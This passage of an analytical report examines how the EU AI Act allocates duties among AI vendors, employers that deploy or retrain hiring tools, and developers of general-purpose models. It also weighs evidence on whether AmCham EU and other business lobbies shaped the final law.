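Article 25 of the final law keeps this approach. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The results for an employer would be roughly these:

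| What the employer does | AmCham EU's approach | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts weights within the vendor's planned settings | Employer answers for its choices | Vendor remains the provider, employer is the deployer |
| Retrains the tool in a way the vendor planned and assessed | Employer answers for the retraining | Vendor remains the provider |
| Retrains it in an unplanned way that affects compliance | Employer answers for the retrained tool | Employer becomes the provider |
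| Sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants | Employer, as it set the purpose | Employer becomes the provider |

The second row shows that Jeppesen's complaint is still partly valid. The Act requires deployers to make sure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative, but it defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, such as an applicant's CV. Old hiring records used for retraining are training data. Read literally, the Act leaves the vendor responsible for the quality of records that only the employer holds, so a careful vendor will restrict retraining or demand assurances about the data.

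When an employer becomes the provider, it must assess the tool itself. The original vendor must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction could end up with all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them, much as critics feared, though by its own choice.

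The law gives contracts a smaller role than AmCham EU wanted. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their component suppliers, but these are meant to secure information and technical access. When one company puts its own name on another's high-risk system, the two companies can allocate obligations differently by contract. Providers have no general right to pass their duties to a customer.

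Article 26 gives deployers more duties than the 2021 proposal did. An employer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, it must inform them and their representatives. AmCham EU had asked for users, as the proposal called deployers, to share more of the responsibility. They now do, but legislators mostly added these duties without taking any away from providers.

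Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, and how people will oversee the system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants must do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer need not. The Commission had not proposed such a duty, and AmCham EU did not request it in its 2022 paper. Articles 25 to 27 will apply to Annex III systems on the same date as the requirements.

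Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict safeguards. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to the providers' customers, known as deployers, because deployers can also cause bias. An employer can therefore lawfully use such data to test a tool it has customised, which it needs to do if it is to answer for the results.

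### General-purpose AI

AmCham EU applied the same reasoning to general-purpose AI in November 2022. It argued that general-purpose tools, and the interfaces that connect them to other software, become AI systems only when someone gives them a use, so a provider's duties should fall on the party that determines the intended purpose. It added that imposing these duties on the original developer would raise the developer's costs whether or not anyone used the tool for something risky.

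This is persuasive for the high-risk requirements. The developer of a model that can write emails, summarise contracts and rank applicants cannot assess every possible use as if it were recruitment. But a rule based entirely on intended purpose gives developers a reason not to state one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that vendors might avoid the Act's ban on manipulative systems by selling general-purpose ones for customers to configure. They also used GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, to show that the distinction between provider and user may not hold when customers can easily set up a model themselves.

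AmCham EU argues, in discussing business software, that responsibility should fall on those able to carry it out. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the finished tool, but only the model's developer can document how it trained the model or correct a flaw in that training. By AmCham EU's reasoning, the developer should also have duties, covering those two tasks.

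Under the final law, the company that turns a model into a recruitment tool is the provider of the high-risk system and must meet Articles 9 to 15. Under Article 53, the model's developer must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A separate annex to the Act covers the information for those companies, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to prepare documentation and inform those companies, unless their models pose systemic risk.

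A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. The law presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under Article 55, the model's developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

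AmCham EU wanted no duties on tools without a particular purpose, but the Act imposes some. It did secure the narrower point that a model does not have to meet the high-risk requirements merely because someone could use it for recruitment. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) sets out the Act's application dates, which are earlier for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers under them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

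## Evidence on whether AmCham EU influenced the law

AmCham EU largely got what it wanted on self-assessment and the definition of AI. It may have persuaded legislators, but other organisations wanted similar things and legislators had their own reasons for these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a research group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, has made a detailed case that lobbying weakened the Act, but its evidence concerns large US technology companies more than AmCham EU.

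### The case that lobbying weakened the Act

Corporate Europe Observatory set out its case in two reports in 2023. The first, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), was based on documents from freedom of information requests, public records of meetings, and interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. When the group published the report in February, it wrote that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The Council and the Parliament had both narrowed the definition of AI and put off the question of general-purpose AI.

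In *Byte by byte*, published during the trilogues, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that technology companies had used their privileged access to secure two more gains. The Parliament had dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and negotiators had agreed in principle that providers could decide for themselves whether a system in an Annex III area was high-risk.

To measure access, the group used lobby meeting records that Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work, had collected on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language. Members of the Parliament had registered 277 such meetings in 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Google, Microsoft and AmCham EU had by far the most. The busiest month was March, when members were proposing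 obligations for general-purpose AI. AmCham EU had seven of that month's 67 meetings, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

Access to the Commission favoured industry more heavily. Senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The five most frequent visitors were all large technology companies, so AmCham EU was not among them.

The documents are better evidence than the counts because they show what lobbyists wanted. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft argued for covering only the most capable foundation models (foundation models are those that developers can adapt to many uses). The press first reported four days later that negotiators were considering separate tiers for such models, so the group concluded that Microsoft had inside information. The group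 quotes no comparable document from AmCham EU.

### What the meeting counts can show

The 2023 meetings came after most of AmCham EU's papers on the Act. The meetings were too late to influence the Commission's proposal or the Council's position, but they could have affected the Parliament's position, since 225 of the 277 took place before its vote in June.

AmCham EU seems to have met members of the Parliament less often before then. *Byte by byte* describes its high ranking as a continuation of previous years, but Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI up to mid-January 2023 and did not list AmCham EU in the top ten, although nine meetings were enough for a place. Both counts are incomplete because only the members leading work on the Act for the Parliament or their political group had to report meetings, and some did so only after the researchers contacted them. Assistants, who do much of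 the drafting, did not have to report any.

Even a complete count of meetings would measure access, not influence on the law. In Schyns's list, the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18 meetings. European Digital Rights had 11, one more than Meta, but later failed to get the high-risk filters removed.

Lobbyists also tend to meet people who already agree with them. MEPs from the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the meetings with industry, and AmCham EU praised amendments from both groups in November 2022. It may have helped shape those amendments, or it may have praised views these groups already held. Axel Voss of the European People's Party objected that classing text generators as high-risk "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", and he probably would have done so without lobbying.

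Whether the lobbying on general-purpose AI looks successful depends on which earlier text is used for comparison. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Under the milder position the Parliament adopted in June, developers of foundation models would have to show authorities the reasonably foreseeable risks, but their models would not automatically be high-risk. This was better for industry than the March proposal but worse than the Commission's 2021 text, which AmCham EU wanted to restore on this point. Schyns had thought strict obligations for general-purpose AI highly unlikely, yet the final Act does impose duties on developers of such models.

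Governments had their own interests too. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called a joint front of France, Germany and Italy "largely successful" in removing most of the binding obligations the Parliament had proposed for general-purpose AI. The group accused Germany's economy minister of echoing the technology companies, but it had also reported that France was trying to build an AI industry around the start-up Mistral AI. A government protecting its own start-ups could want the same changes as AmCham EU without having been influenced by it.

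There is even less evidence from the Council, whose diplomats do not have to declare their meetings. Schyns acknowledged that this secrecy made it hard to establish how the lobbying had worked there, but thought the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect".

### Who else asked for the same things

Several other business associations published comments on the proposal in 2021. DIGITALEUROPE and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) did so in August and DOT Europe in September. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, followed in October with *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021). A year later the American government sent European officials an informal paper, the U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*. Their main requests compare with AmCham EU's as follows:

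| Organisation | Definition of AI | High-risk category | Division of duties | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmCham EU, 2022 | Use the OECD's | Only systems that influence decisions and involve actual risks | By ability to comply, and by contract | Keep self-assessment |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021 | Narrow it and add autonomy | Only explicit recommendations or decisions | Users comply if they turn a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system | Praises self-assessment |
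| DIGITALEUROPE, 2021 | Only techniques that may pose a high risk | A more concrete list without trivial uses | By ability to comply, and by contract | Calls the procedures complex and costly |
| DOT Europe, 2021 | Exclude purely statistical systems | Only dangerous and harmful uses | Clarify along the supply chain | Simplify enforcement |
| BusinessEurope, 2021 | Use that of the Commission's expert group | Distinguish uses by actual risk | By ability to comply | Welcomes self-assessment |
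| U.S. Government, 2022 | Narrow it further | Assess the risk of each system | Separate the makers of general-purpose AI from those who build on it | Avoid disproportionate effects on trade |

BusinessEurope and AmCham EU also used similar wording. In 2021 BusinessEurope wanted to distinguish uses of AI by "the actual risk they pose to fundamental rights and/or health and safety". A year later, AmCham EU's second criterion was "actual risks to fundamental rights and/or health and safety". AmCham EU might have used the phrase first, in its July 2021 paper, but legislators could have taken the idea from either organisation.

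Legislators did not adopt AmCham EU's most distinctive request, a two-part test for high-risk systems. Its request for the OECD's definition also stands out in the table, but AmCham EU credited the Czech Presidency of the Council with already moving toward it.

These organisations had ties to one another. Microsoft belonged to DOT Europe while a Microsoft employee was vice-chair of AmCham EU's digital committee, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commissions an annual economic study jointly with AmCham EU. Legislators may therefore have heard one company's request from several associations. This makes AmCham EU's own contribution harder to isolate, though the repetition may have made legislators more likely to accept the request.

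Large companies also lobby for themselves. According to The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, the five largest US technology companies together held more meetings with members of the Parliament than AmCham EU and the American diplomatic mission combined. The comparison covers a later period and is not limited to the AI Act, but it suggests that such companies do not depend on AmCham EU to reach lawmakers.

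The American government had channels to the EU that no association had, including a joint trade and technology council. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that the government's paper went to selected officials in some EU capitals and at the Commission, and largely repeated comments from March 2022. The government argued that suppliers of general-purpose AI may have "limited visibility" of how others use it. AmCham EU made a similar argument the next month about providers that sell to other businesses. The two papers don't show whether the government took its arguments from American companies or reached them separately.

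### Changes that were already under way

The November 2022 paper probably came too late to change the Council's position. AmCham EU's website dates it 27 November. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the Council had settled its text on 18 November, before ministers formally adopted it in December. The exemption for "purely accessory" output was already in the Czech Presidency's draft by October, when the American government quoted it in its own paper.

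AmCham EU endorsed the Presidency's narrower definition in its paper but did not claim credit for it. Three days later, BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council for its decisions on the definition and the high-risk category. AmCham EU's earlier "key amendments" could have reached the Council in time, but this can't be checked without their text or date.

The Commission's proposal included self-assessment, so if AmCham EU influenced that rule, it most likely did so through its 2020 responses. Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies lobbied the Commission for self-assessment while it was drafting the proposal, so the timing is consistent with such influence. But the EU's product-safety model already allowed self-assessment, and the Commission gave a practical reason for using it: "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated".

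AmCham EU may also have helped defeat the amendments that would have required outside assessment for every use in Annex III. This kind of influence is particularly hard to detect because successful lobbying leaves the text unchanged. The shortage of qualified assessors was reason enough for a legislator to reject those amendments, even without lobbying from AmCham EU.

Five days after the political agreement of December 2023, AmCham EU said that "there remain key issues" for the technical meetings to address. It did not name the issues or present the agreement as a victory. The statement suggests that AmCham EU had not got everything it wanted, but this is weak evidence, because a lobby group has good reason to keep asking for changes while negotiators are still working on the wording.

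### Research on preferences and influence

Political scientists have studied more systematically what organisations wanted from the law. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed the 2020 consultation on the White Paper, to which AmCham EU also responded. They started with 1,216 submissions and removed those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and unidentified respondents. This left 505, of which 201 came from companies and business associations.

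The Commission had asked respondents to rate the importance of various statements from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged six answers about possible harms from AI, such as discrimination, to measure concern. They averaged six more about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and the quality of training data, to measure support for strict rules. Their statistical models gave these predicted averages:

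| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but their score of 4.18 on strict rules still indicates support for mandatory requirements. AmCham EU's support for a risk-based law was therefore not unusual. Technology companies and their associations scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. AmCham EU's members outside the technology industry may have wanted much the same rules as its technology members, although the questions were too general to show whether they agreed on particular requests, such as the definition of AI.

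Tallberg and colleagues recorded respondents' preferences about ten months before the Commission published its proposal. They did not compare the answers with any version of the law, so the scores cannot be used to judge whether business influenced it.

More recent work mostly concerns other texts or the methods of lobbying. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covered a Corporate Europe Observatory report on the code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the Digital Omnibus proposals article by article with the demands of large technology companies. Their method is closer to the one needed here, but the Omnibus amends the Act, so the comparison cannot show who shaped the 2024 text.

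CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an academic study, published in August 2026, in which Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that the EU gives technology companies a growing role in carrying out the rules meant to govern them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a study by another team, which used news articles to identify 27 patterns by which companies shape regulation to suit their interests.

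No published study appears to trace AmCham EU's requests from one draft of the Act to the next. To do this, a researcher would need AmCham EU's two missing papers, the drafts of the Act from just before and after each paper, and a record of who in the Council and the Parliament received the papers.
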